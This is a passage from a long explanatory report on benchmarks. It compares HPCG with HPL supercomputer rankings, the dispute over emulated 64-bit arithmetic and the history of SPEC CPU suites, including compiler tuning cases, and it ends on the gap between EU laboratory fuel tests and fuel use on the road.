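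2. It sweeps forwards and backwards through the grid, adjusting each value to fit its own equation. This "preconditioner" provides a rough solution that improves the next direction.
3. It adds up two sums over the whole grid, which determine the length of the step and the next direction.
4. It updates the solution, the remaining error and the direction.

Memory speed limits the first two steps. Each coefficient takes up eight bytes, plus typically four for its position in the table, so the program reads 12 bytes for every two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's B200 chip can read about 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for 1.3 trillion operations, but its arithmetic units could perform about 40 trillion, so they would be idle about 97% of the time. Operators can raise an HPL score by choosing a larger problem, but that doesn't work here because the arithmetic and the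 memory traffic grow at the same rate, as HPCG's developers explain.

The network matters because each processor holds only one block of the grid. For the first step, it needs the values just outside its block from neighbouring processors. The sums in the third step are more demanding, since every processor must contribute its part and then wait for the total. Dongarra and Heroux write that this waiting can become the biggest obstacle to using more processors. They add that fast global sums are often the main advantage of an expensive supercomputer over a similar-sized cluster of ordinary parts.

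The benchmark's grid is perfectly regular, which makes it easy to generate at any size. A programmer could use this regularity to avoid storing the positions of the coefficients, or use the table's symmetry to store only half of the coefficients. Dongarra and Heroux prohibited both shortcuts so that the memory traffic would resemble that of an irregular problem, though engineers with a regular grid of their own would use them. Under the HPCG rules, official runs must last at least 30 minutes, and the problem must be large enough that an unrealistic share of it doesn't fit in the cache, the small, fast memory on the chip.

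Conjugate-gradient benchmarks already existed, including one in NASA's NAS Parallel Benchmarks that placed the nonzero coefficients of its matrix at random. Dongarra and Heroux rejected it because the best way to divide such a matrix among processors is unrelated to which points are neighbours in physical space. Although the benchmark used the same mathematical method as real simulations, its processors would have exchanged data in a different pattern.

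### HPCG scores as a share of HPL scores

The table lists the ten highest HPCG scores in TOP500's June 2026 ranking, *HPCG* (2026). The last column is each machine's HPCG score divided by its HPL score.

| Machine | HPL rank | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG rank | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2,198 | 1 | 22.0 | 1.00% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 1,809 | 2 | 17.4 | 0.96% |
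| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 442 | 3 | 16.0 | 3.62% |
| Frontier (US) | 3 | 1,353 | 4 | 14.1 | 1.04% |
| HPC7 (Italy) | 6 | 572 | 5 | 5.95 | 1.04% |
| Aurora (US) | 4 | 1,012 | 6 | 5.61 | 0.55% |
| LUMI (Finland) | 11 | 380 | 7 | 4.59 | 1.21% |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 21 | 135 | 8 | 3.76 | 2.78% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10 | 435 | 9 | 3.67 | 0.84% |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 12 | 241 | 10 | 3.11 | 1.29% |

Supercomputers vary widely in the share of their HPL speed that they reach on HPCG, and Fugaku's share is 6.5 times Aurora's. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL, but Fugaku is 2.9 times as fast as Aurora on HPCG.

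Accelerators alone can't explain these differences. LineShine has no accelerators, according to 翁, yet its share is about the same as that of El Capitan, which does. Fugaku has none either. Its designers paired unusually fast memory with processors of moderate arithmetic speed, and this balance matters more than the type of chip.

The top three kept their places in November. South Korea's new HANGANG entered in eighth place with 4.29 petaflop/s, 1.25% of its HPL score. It uses the same Nvidia chips and model of HPE hardware as Alps, which reached only 0.84%. Newer software or better preparation may explain the difference, so an HPCG score, like an HPL score, doesn't measure the hardware alone.

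The two benchmarks also show different rates of progress. Fugaku set its current scores in 2020, when it led both rankings. Since then, the best HPL score has risen fivefold, while the best HPCG score has risen only 38%. Fugaku's very fast memory makes it an extreme starting point, and the difference would be smaller measured from a more typical machine. Still, a scientist whose program behaves like HPCG would have gained very little from the top machines of the past six years.

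The gap seems to have widened since 2016, as Dongarra and Heroux expected. That year The Next Platform reported that leading machines typically reached 2–3% of their theoretical peak on HPCG, and Japan's K Computer 4.9%. In June 2026 LineShine reached 0.8%, El Capitan 0.6% and Aurora 0.3%. A falling share isn't necessarily bad for scientists, since extra arithmetic units don't harm a program that can't use them, but the laboratory could have spent the money for those units on faster memory.

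### Whether HPCG predicts applications

Dongarra and Heroux set two requirements for the new benchmark, HPCG. It should rank machines as real applications would, and efforts to raise the score should also make those applications faster. They promised extensive tests against applications, but the evidence that HPCG meets the first requirement is still limited and consists mostly of single cases.

A supercomputer can score low on HPCG and still be used for good science. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place on HPL in June 2016, reached only 0.3% of its peak on HPCG, yet three of that year's finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize had run their programs on it, The Next Platform reported. The finalists were expert teams who had adapted their programs to the machine, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary program would have run well.

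The brain simulation on LineShine fits better. It ran at 24.4 petaflop/s, close to the machine's HPCG score of 22.0, but this is only one program, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Critics also say that HPCG is just another version of STREAM, a test of how fast a computer can read and write long lists of numbers. HPCG's developers call this simplistic because their benchmark also tests other parts of the machine, such as the network. The estimate for the B200, that memory speed alone implies 3% of peak, suggests that the critics are largely right about a single chip. CHIE-4, which has B200 chips, came close to that estimate, with an HPCG score that was 2.8% of its HPL score.

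Heroux told The Next Platform that the two benchmarks are "book-ends", and that it is dangerous to treat either as more important. A simple model shows what this means for choosing a machine. Assume that a program performs a share f of its operations at the machine's HPL speed and the rest at its HPCG speed. Its overall speed is then

speed = 1 / (f/HPL + (1 − f)/HPCG)

| Share of operations at HPL speed | Aurora (petaflop/s) | Fugaku (petaflop/s) |
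|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 11 | 31 |
| 95% | 102 | 190 |
| 99% | 362 | 349 |
| 100% | 1,012 | 442 |

For a program that performs 95% of its operations at HPL speed, Fugaku would still be nearly twice as fast, because Aurora would spend most of its time on the other 5%. Aurora would be faster only if that share exceeded about 98.9%. Real programs also have parts that run at intermediate speeds, so the crossover would vary, but the HPL ranking of these two machines would be right only for programs that consist almost entirely of dense arithmetic.

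### Why HPL remained the main ranking

HPCG's developers wanted it to provide an alternative ranking of the TOP500 systems, as the Green500 does by energy efficiency. They never intended it to replace HPL, which they valued for the same reasons as the TOP500's organisers do. HPCwire reported that Dongarra said the same when he and Heroux presented the proposal in Leipzig.

HPCG also has far fewer results than HPL. Its first list, in 2014, had 15 entries, and its November 2025 list had 129 (HPCG, 2025), just over a quarter of the number of machines on the TOP500. The June 2013 TOP500 list alone drew about 800 HPL submissions, one of its compilers told The Register (*What should replace Linpack for ranking supercomputers?*, 2013). HPCG results can be used to compare particular machines, but with so few entries, their total is a poor measure of growth in supercomputing as a whole.

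Even some of the leading machines have no HPCG result. JUPITER Booster, fifth on HPL, still had none in June 2026. It uses the same type of Nvidia chip as Alps and HANGANG. If its ratio of HPCG to HPL performance were between theirs, it would score 8–12 petaflop/s on HPCG and replace HPC7 in fifth place.

Sites have less to gain from HPCG because politicians watch the main list. According to The Register, the director of the Korean centre that now runs HANGANG learned this in 2013, when Korea slipped down that list and people in power were displeased. An HPCG score may be more useful to scientists, but it is hard to explain to those people when it is 1% of the score used for the main list.

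### Blue Waters and the cost of opting out

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois refused to run Linpack on Blue Waters, a large machine built by Cray. It chose instead to judge the machine by its performance on real applications.

This was a reasonable way to buy a computer. NCSA knew which programs its scientists would run, and money spent on raising an HPL score might have bought memory or ordinary processors that those programs needed more. HPCwire described the same conflict at other centres, where designers had to choose between a high place on the list and a machine tailored to its applications.

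Blue Waters' absence from the list made it harder for others to compare it with similar machines. Titan came from the same manufacturer and also combined ordinary and graphics processors, but the 2013 list had a score for Titan and none for Blue Waters. Application results were no substitute, because the time a climate model takes depends on the size of its grid, the period it covers and the skill of the people who adapted the code. Another centre could have made a fair comparison only by running the same programs with the same inputs. The list's combined score also leaves out Blue Waters, as it does the Chinese machines that later stayed off the list.

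### Trading precision for speed

HPL-MxP, the separate ranking that allows low-precision arithmetic, depends on refining a rough first answer. For example, a machine that keeps two digits solves 3x = 1 and gets 0.33. An exact check gives 3 × 0.33 = 0.99, which is 0.01 too low. The machine then solves 3d = 0.01, gets d = 0.0033 and adds it to the first answer, making 0.3333. Each further round adds two correct digits. With n equations, most of the work, about (2/3)n³ operations, uses low precision. The checks use high precision, but each takes only about 2n² operations.

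Some machines gain much more from this method than others. In TOP500 (2026), Aurora's score is 11.5 times its HPL score, while LineShine's is 3.6 times. Buyers can learn more about hardware for AI from this ranking than from HPL, but training an AI model doesn't involve solving equations and then refining the answer.

Refinement also needs a first answer that is roughly right. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = y = 1, but if the last number changes to 2.0002, the solution becomes x = 0 and y = 2. Such systems are called badly conditioned because tiny errors in the input cause large errors in the answer. A machine that keeps three digits would round both equations to x + y = 2, leaving no unique solution to refine. The equations in HPL-MxP don't have this problem, but those in some scientific programs do.

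### The dispute over emulated 64-bit arithmetic

Emulation builds each 64-bit multiplication out of smaller ones. For example, a device that can multiply only two-digit numbers can still compute 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting 1,234 into 12 and 34, and 5,678 into 56 and 78. The four small products are 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. With zeros added for place value, they sum to 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, which is the exact answer. The Ozaki scheme applies this idea to whole matrices. It needs many more multiplications, but the small ones can be so much faster on an AI chip that the total time still falls.

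Changes in the chips create the incentive to emulate 64-bit arithmetic. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, compares two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The B200 performs about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but the later B300, which Nvidia rebalanced for AI, performs about 1.3 trillion. For the newer Rubin chip, Nvidia advertises about 33 trillion per second with its own 64-bit units and about 200 trillion with emulated matrix multiplication.

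Nvidia argues that emulation can be as accurate as ordinary floating-point arithmetic if the software checks the numbers first. The main danger is mixing large and small numbers. Suppose a calculation multiplies 1,000,000 by 0.000001 and 0.000002 by 1,000,000, then adds the products. The answer is 1 + 2 = 3. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gets this right because each number has its own exponent. The emulation instead puts all the numbers in a row or column on one scale. If that scale has eight digits and starts at the millions, both small numbers become zero, and so does the answer.

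*Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) describes software that addresses this problem. It works out how many extra digits are needed by comparing the largest exponents in the row and the column with the exponent of the largest product. In the example, that gives 6 + 6 − 0 = 12 extra digits, which is enough to keep both small numbers at full precision. If a calculation would need too many digits, the software uses the chip's own 64-bit units instead. In the paper's tests, the checks added less than 10% to the running time. In favourable cases, emulation was 2.3 times as fast as native 64-bit multiplication on Nvidia's GB200, and 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, which has very little 64-bit hardware.

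Nvidia also reports gains in BerkeleyGW, a program for studying the electrons in materials, so the technique is useful beyond benchmarks. Dan Ernst of Nvidia defended it in TechBriefly (2026) by saying that the company already had the low-precision hardware and that making use of available hardware is "the history of supercomputing".

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in accelerators, disagrees. Its engineer Nicholas Malaya told TechBriefly that emulation works well for well-conditioned systems such as those in HPL, but that in materials science and combustion "suddenly it starts to break down". He also objected that Nvidia's version doesn't fully follow the floating-point standard, for example in distinguishing positive from negative zero. Schwarz and colleagues admit this. Another objection is that emulation takes up extra memory, and Lockwood notes in *Ozaki scheme* that many scientific programs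 are already short of it.

AMD and Nvidia both have products to sell. AMD (2026) promotes its MI430X chip by arguing that 64-bit arithmetic is "foundational for scientific discovery", and the researchers who tested Nvidia's method work for Nvidia. Malaya's warning about accuracy is strongest against older versions of emulation, in which the user had to choose the number of digits and could choose too few. Newer checks deal with much of that problem, but when the software falls back on a chip's own 64-bit units, it keeps the accuracy and loses the speed advantage. The fallback would be very slow on a B300. In Matsuoka's model, emulated multiplication on that chip runs at up to 135 trillion operations per second, about a hundred times the native rate.

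Matsuoka, who directs the Japanese centre that operates Fugaku, generally supports emulation. But he concedes that it doesn't currently save time when a program multiplies a sparse table by a single list of numbers, because converting the numbers takes longer than the faster multiplication saves. This multiplication is the first step in every round of HPCG. His figures come largely from a model, and he has not yet published the measurements that would test it.

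If the TOP500's organisers lifted their ban on emulation, a Rubin machine's HPL score might rise several-fold with no change to the hardware, while its HPCG score would stay about the same. If they keep the ban, the list will understate how fast AI chips can solve dense equations accurately. But an accurate HPL solution wouldn't settle AMD's doubts about combustion codes, because HPL's equations are well conditioned.

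## Processor tests built from real programs and replaced every few years

Most servers run databases, compile programs and compress files, and never solve systems of equations like those in HPL or HPCG. Buyers want to know which processor does these jobs fastest. Testers first imitated this workload with small artificial programs, but the results became meaningless as compilers improved. In 1989 a group of manufacturers switched to a collection of real programs, which they have replaced six times since.

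### Artificial programs that compilers could skip

Harold Curnow and Brian Wichmann wrote Whetstone at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in the early 1970s to test floating-point arithmetic. Reinhold Weicker followed in 1984 with Dhrystone, which mostly handles whole numbers and text. Each is a short program that performs basic operations, such as additions and comparisons, in proportions similar to those counted in real programs. Dhrystone has about 300 lines, in a main program and 11 short subroutines, and reads no input.

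The weak point was the compiler, the software that translates a program's text into processor instructions. A compiler may change or leave out any step as long as the output stays the same. If a program adds up a million numbers and never prints the sum, the compiler can delete the whole calculation. In its overview of the current suite, SPEC gives the example of a test that runs a loop a billion times. One compiler may seem a billion times faster than another only because it removed the loop.

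Compilers can also take shortcuts when a test's data is fixed in advance. One loop in Whetstone starts with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, multiplies and subtracts them, and ends with 1, 2 and 3 again. A compiler that detects this beforehand can skip the repetitions. Weicker included subroutine calls in Dhrystone because real programs make so many, but compilers copied the few lines of each subroutine into the main program, which left no calls to time. Dhrystone also copies texts that are always 30 characters long, so the compiler can move them in a few large pieces, which it couldn't do if the length were unknown.

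Real programs usually benefit much less from the same techniques, because most of their steps affect the output and depend on data that arrives while they run. A new compiler could therefore raise a Dhrystone score sharply but hardly speed up a customer's database.

### From run times to a score

The first SPEC CPU suite contained ten programs, including a C compiler and a circuit simulator. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, which testers compile for their own machines and may modify only in a few narrow cases. SPEC's tools check the output of every run, so a program that stops halfway with an error doesn't count as fast. SPEC designed the score to reflect the processor, memory and compiler together, and it measures little of a machine's disk, network or graphics performance.

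For each program, the tools divide its running time on a fixed reference machine by its running time on the tested machine. Testers run each program three times and use the median time, or twice and use the slower time. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios, which for three programs is the cube root of their product.

In the following made-up example, machine A is four times as fast as the reference machine on everything, while machine B is very uneven.

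| | Compiler | Database | Compression | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on reference machine | 400 s | 600 s | 900 s | | |
| Time on A | 100 s | 150 s | 225 s | | |
| Time on B | 400 s | 200 s | 100 s | | |
| A's ratios | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B's ratios | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 4.33 |

The machines rank differently under the two means. Now suppose SPEC had instead chosen a reference machine that needed only 300 seconds for compression. A's last ratio falls to 1.33 and B's to 3. The arithmetic means become 3.11 for A and 2.33 for B, which puts A ahead although neither machine has changed. The geometric means become 2.77 and 2.08, so A still leads by a third on that measure.

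The reason is that the reference times cancel out. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the times on the reference machine, and the As and Bs are the times on the two tested machines, then

score of A / score of B = ∛(R₁/A₁ × R₂/A₂ × R₃/A₃) / ∛(R₁/B₁ × R₂/B₂ × R₃/B₃) = ∛(B₁/A₁ × B₂/A₂ × B₃/A₃)

The final expression contains no R, so any reference machine gives the same ranking and the same relative distances.

The geometric mean doesn't measure how long customers will wait, however. Running each of the three programs once takes 475 seconds on A and 700 on B, so A is 47% faster at that job, not 33%. A customer who mainly compresses files would be better off with B, which compresses them 2.25 times as fast. SPEC publishes the result for every program, so such customers can ignore the overall score.

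That calculation, which SPEC calls SPECspeed, is for one copy of each program running at a time. Servers usually handle many jobs at once, so SPEC also publishes SPECrate, for which the tester runs several copies together and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. In SPEC's example, the reference machine took 638 seconds to run one copy of a program that plays the board game Othello, and another machine took 294.95 seconds to run four copies, so the ratio is 4 × 638/294.95 = 8.65.

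### How SPEC chooses the programs

The current suite is SPEC CPU 2026, which SPEC (2026) released on 5 May 2026 to succeed CPU 2017. The committee examined more than 70 applications and chose 38, which make up 52 benchmarks because many appear in both a speed and a rate version. The applications include a Python interpreter, the SQLite database, a chess engine, a neural translation program and a model of regional ocean currents.

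AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia sit on the committee. Each has a reason to favour programs that suit its own chips, and to object when a rival does the same. The programs must also run correctly on everybody's hardware, which excludes many candidates. At one stage in the work on the 2000 suite, only 19 of 34 candidates met that requirement.

SPEC reduces the programs' dependence on particular hardware. As in other portable tests, this makes the programs somewhat less realistic, and SPEC warns that they may perform differently from the commercial versions.

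SPEC isn't entirely consistent about how much buyers can learn from its results. In a post about the new suite, it promises "a direct connection between the benchmark results and what users will experience". In its overview, it is more careful and advises buyers to test their own applications if they can. That advice is easier to defend because buyers' workloads differ so much.

Still, the suite covers many more kinds of work than HPL. Fourteen programs contribute to the integer rate score, from compilers to network simulators, and a processor that is good only at dense arithmetic would do badly on most of them. A broad suite also limits what a manufacturer can gain by tuning for one program. In a suite of ten, doubling the speed of one program multiplies the score by the tenth root of 2, an increase of 7%. But the increase is the same whichever program is doubled in speed, so engineers have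 a reason to look for the one that is easiest to speed up.

### matrix300 and the first suite

The easiest program in the first suite was matrix300, which multiplied 300-by-300 tables of numbers. Each table took up 720,000 bytes, more than the cache of a typical workstation in 1990 could hold, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for main memory.

Compiler writers solved this with blocking, which HPL also uses. Multiplying two n-by-n tables in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of two numbers each, so without a cache the processor would fetch 2n³ numbers, or 54 million for n = 300. A blocked program divides the tables into squares of b by b numbers. For each pair of squares, it fetches 2b² numbers and uses them for b³ multiplications. There are (n/b)³ pairs, so it fetches 2n³/b numbers in total, or 1.8 million with b = 30. Three squares of that size fit into 22 kilobytes.

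Manufacturers that used a commercial preprocessor called KAP could raise their result on matrix300 by a factor of five or more. Since the suite had ten programs, a fivefold gain on one multiplied the overall score by the tenth root of 5, or about 1.17. A machine appeared 17% faster even if the other nine programs ran as before.

IBM's compiler did something similar. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, compares two compilers on an IBM Powerstation 550. The newer one greatly raised the result for matrix300 and also improved the result for nasa7, another program built around small mathematical loops. The testers used special compiler settings for those two programs but not for the others.

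Blocking is a legitimate optimization that gives correct answers and speeds up many scientific programs, so a customer who multiplied large tables got the full benefit. But matrix300, which counted for a tenth of the score, consisted almost entirely of the one calculation that blocking helps, and most customers' programs did hardly any of it. SPEC left matrix300 out of its second suite in 1992.

In *gcc as benchmark?* (1995), John Mashey, who had helped found SPEC, wrote that "natural improvements in compilers" had spoiled the matrix300 benchmark. He contrasted this with the "frenzied efforts" of compiler writers to crack a test. He thought that benchmarks degrade over time even when their designers try very hard. His distinction matters for judging the manufacturers, but the scores overstated general performance in either case.

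### The Intel compiler notice of 2024

The second case concerned xalancbmk, a program in CPU 2017 that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. In February 2024 SPEC began attaching a notice to results from certain versions of Intel's compiler. According to the notice, the compiler used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to perform a transformation "that has narrow applicability". SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimisation.

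ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) was the first to report the notices. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later reported more than 2,600 flagged results, mostly for Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server processors.

Two results for the same chip, the Xeon Gold 6418H, give an idea of the size of the effect. The first, a flagged result from July 2023 (SPEC, 2023), is for a server with two chips running 96 copies of each program. The second, from April 2024, after the ban (SPEC, 2024), is for a server with four chips running 192 copies. Dividing each score by the number of copies makes the two roughly comparable.

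| Score per copy | July 2023, flagged | April 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xalancbmk | 9.50 | 6.35 | −33% |
| Overall score | 4.80 | 4.64 | −3.5% |

On seven other programs, the two servers were within 4% of each other. The optimisation therefore seems to have made xalancbmk about 1.5 times as fast and raised the overall score by about 4% (the tenth root of 1.5 is 1.04). This is a rough estimate because the servers were different models. Tom's Hardware cites a figure of up to 9% from Phoronix, a hardware-testing website. In a suite of ten programs, that would require xalancbmk to run 2.4 times as fast.

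In ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, a Dell server with newer, faster Intel chips and a newer compiler beat an older HPE server on nine of the ten programs but was clearly slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome concluded that Intel had gained a single-digit percentage overall.

A difference of a few percent is small compared with the progress between generations of processors, but it can change which of two similar chips scores higher. Testers rarely use Intel's compiler for AMD chips, and ServeTheHome found no AMD results among those flagged, so a buyer choosing between the two makers could have picked the wrong machine.

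The notice also came late. The optimisation was in compiler versions from 2022 and early 2023, and Intel had already removed it from the version most testers used for its next generation of chips. SPEC left the old scores in its database for historical reference, so anyone who downloads them without the notes will mix inflated results with sound ones.

### What the rules forbid, and who enforces them

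SPEC has long required that optimisations also help programs outside the suite. Under its rules for CPU 2026, every optimisation must produce correct code for a wider class of programs, and the vendor must support and recommend it for that class. The rules prohibit "benchmark specials", which are optimisations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written software.

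A compiler must not recognise a benchmark by its name, contain parts of its code, or rely on information that the compiler's developers could only have obtained from the benchmark. A vendor can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independent, real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs with and without it. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, the committee has to judge how widely the method applies.

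The 1.75% threshold is low. A method that made one SPEC program 50% faster and a single outside program 2% faster would pass, and it would be allowed unless somebody showed that it broke one of the clear prohibitions. The score would rise far more than performance in most customers' work. Blocking would have passed easily, so this rule alone wouldn't have prevented the matrix300 problem. SPEC also explicitly permits testers to try many combinations of compiler settings and keep the best.

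SPEC also limits this kind of tuning in its "base" score, for which testers must use the same settings for all programs in the same language. For the optional "peak" score, they may choose settings for each program, so special settings for two programs, like those on the IBM machine, are possible only in peak. The base rule didn't stop the Intel case, because the optimisation was part of the compiler and worked with the common settings.

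SPEC has no auditor like the TPC's and assumes that testers are honest. Its committee reviews results for its own website, but companies may publish elsewhere without review. If they do, any SPEC member can demand the full data, which the company must make available within ten working days. SPEC can then require a new test or act against a result that breaks the rules.

This leaves most of the checking to competitors, who have the knowledge and the motive to do it. They can easily check whether a server had the stated memory or used the permitted settings. Finding a narrow transformation inside a compiler is much harder, since it may show up only as one suspiciously good result among ten. More than 2,600 results appeared before SPEC flagged them, which suggests that peer review is slow to catch such cases.

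### Why each suite has to end

SPEC followed its 1989 suite with new ones in 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. The intervals grew from three years to eleven, then fell to nine. Tuning is one reason to replace a suite, and another is that hardware outgrows the programs. The three tables in matrix300 take up about 2.2 megabytes and would fit easily in the 60-megabyte shared cache of a Xeon Gold 6418H, so the program would hardly test main memory. SPEC therefore raised the memory requirement for the speed tests from 16 to 64 gigabytes in CPU 2026.

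The software people use also changes. heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* lists the Python interpreter and SQLite among the additions, and calls it surprising that SPEC dropped the Blender rendering program and the x264 video encoder without replacement. The new suite is therefore a better guide for some buyers but a worse one for someone who renders films. The programs that SPEC kept have new data or newer code, so their old and new results can't be compared.

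Scores from before and after a replacement cannot be compared directly. A server with Intel's Xeon Platinum 8490H chips scored 1,020 on the integer rate test of CPU 2017 (SPEC, 2023). Another server with the same chips scored 419 on the corresponding test of CPU 2026 (SPEC, 2026). Both ran 240 copies. SPEC explains in its overview that lower scores are normal because the new reference machine is faster than the old one, so the 59% drop does not mean that the chips became slower.

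Scores could easily be corrected for a faster reference machine, but the programs, data and rules have also changed, so SPEC provides no conversion formula and allows no comparison across versions. In its own trials, early versions of the new suite showed a "far from perfect" correlation with CPU 2017. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a personal website, offers unofficial conversions between the older suites.

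A new suite may change chips' rankings less than their scores. In unofficial runs, ServeTheHome found that CPU 2026 didn't significantly change the order of the Intel, AMD and Nvidia desktop chips it tested. This suggests that large differences between chips carry over to the new suite, but the sample was small, and closely matched chips could still change order.

SPEC's transition rules create some overlap between the suites. Starting three months after CPU 2026's release, anyone submitting a CPU 2017 result also had to submit one for CPU 2026, and SPEC planned to stop accepting CPU 2017 results after six months, in November 2026. Owners may keep running the old suite and publish the results if they disclose that SPEC has retired it. A historian could continue the old series this way, but it would describe programs and data that fewer and fewer people use. The TOP500's organisers accepted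 that drawback to preserve their trend, whereas SPEC chose up-to-date programs because its main audience is people about to buy a computer.

The meaning of a score also changes between replacements. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* explains that results on the same hardware typically rise as a suite ages, especially soon after its release, because compiler developers work on its programs. If a new processor beats one that was tested four years earlier, part of the lead may therefore come from the newer compiler. To learn how much faster the new processor is, someone would have to test the old one again with the newer compiler. Customers who compile their own programs can get some of the compiler's gain on their old machines, but those who buy software ready-made have to wait until its publisher switches compilers.

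## Laboratory fuel tests for cars and fuel use on the road

Few owners count how many jobs a server finishes in daily use, so it is hard to say how much a SPEC score differs from real performance. Fuel tests for cars are easier to check, because drivers know how far they have driven and how much fuel they have bought. In Europe, researchers have compared such records with the official results for cars built since 2001. The gap between the two grew for about 15 years, until most of the official improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, and it shrank when regulators replaced the test.

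### How the laboratory test works

Every new car model in the European Union needs official values for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions. A technician puts the car's driven wheels on rollers and follows a curve on a screen that sets the speed for every second. Instruments measure the CO₂ in the exhaust. Nearly all the carbon in the fuel turns into CO₂, so either value can be calculated from the other. A litre of petrol produces about 2.28 kg of CO₂, so a car using 6 litres per 100 km emits about 137 g/km.

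A car on rollers meets no wind, so the rollers have to supply the resistance. To find out how much, the manufacturer's staff drive the car up to speed on a test track, put it in neutral and record how quickly it slows down. From this they calculate the three "road load coefficients" a, b and c in the formula

resistance = a + bv + cv²

where v is the speed. The tyres account for most of a, and the air for most of c.

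Until 2017 the prescribed speed curve was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators last amended in the 1990s. It lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km, with four identical rounds of town driving and one faster stretch that included ten seconds at 120 km/h. The car took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h from a standstill, and it stood still for about a quarter of the time. The test included no hills or cold weather and hardly any motorway driving. Technicians also switched off the air conditioning, which virtually all new cars have.

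The rules also gave manufacturers much freedom. The laboratory could be as warm as 30 °C, which saves fuel because a warm engine has less friction. The battery could be full at the start, so the engine didn't have to charge it. The driver could stay up to 2 km/h below the prescribed speed, and the weight of optional equipment didn't count. The manufacturer could declare a CO₂ value up to 4% below the one measured.

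Each of these choices has a small effect, but the effects multiply. If five choices each lowered the result by 4%, the official value would be 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.815 of what a stricter laboratory would find, and the car would use 23% more fuel there than the official value.

All of this was legal, unlike the software that Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to installing in its diesel cars. That software detected the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. The fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, which are a health hazard, and had little to do with fuel consumption.

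### Collecting fuel records from drivers

The main evidence on the gap comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that published a series of annual studies with the Dutch institute TNO. The sixth study, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), combined data from 15 sources in eight countries, covering about 1.3 million cars. Most of the records came from leasing firms and from companies that issue fuel cards to business drivers. Records for another 187,000 cars came from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers fill the tank to the brim and enter their mileage and litres at each stop. Car magazines and motoring clubs contributed a few thousand test drives.

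The gap is the difference between fuel consumption on the road and the official value, divided by the official value. Tietge and colleagues averaged it separately for private and company cars, then gave the two averages equal weight because each group makes up about half of new sales. The combined average rose from 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. For a car with an official value of 5.1 litres per 100 km, a 39% gap means 2 extra litres per 100 km, or about 300 extra litres a year for someone who drives 15,000 km. At €1.30 a litre, the extra fuel cost almost €400.

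People who record every visit to a petrol station may not drive like everyone else, but this doesn't affect the trend if they differ in the same way every year. A German household survey designed to represent the whole population also gave results close to those from Spritmonitor.de. Estimates of the gap for 2017 range from 29% to 48%, but the gap grew in all 15 sources.

### How much of the improvement reached the road

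Tietge and colleagues also estimated average emissions on the road by applying the Spritmonitor.de gap to the official average for new cars in the EU.

| Year | Official CO₂ (g/km) | Estimated CO₂ on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 51 g/km (30%), but emissions on the road fell by only 19 g/km (10%), which is 37% of the official improvement.

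If the gap had stayed at 7%, emissions on the road would also have fallen by 30%. Instead, the ratio of road to official emissions rose from 1.07 to 1.37, so emissions on the road fell by only about 10% (0.70 × 1.37/1.07 ≈ 0.90).

A later ICCT study suggests a slightly larger loss. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, recalculated the Spritmonitor.de series with different weights and filters and found gaps of 4% for 2001 and 37% for 2016. Applied to the official averages, these gaps imply that real-world CO2 emissions fell from 177 to 162 g/km, which is 29% of the official improvement.

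In 2009 the EU set binding limits on the average official CO₂ value of each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for exceeding them. Official emissions fell by about 3% a year afterwards, up from about 1% before. The industry met the 2015 target of 130 g/km two years early, but those cars emitted about 166 g/km on the road.

### Separating the causes

The fall in official emissions values could explain only three of the 30 percentage points of growth in the gap. If cars always emitted 12 g/km more on the road than in the laboratory, the gap would grow from 7% to 10% of the official value as that value fell from 170 to 119 g/km.

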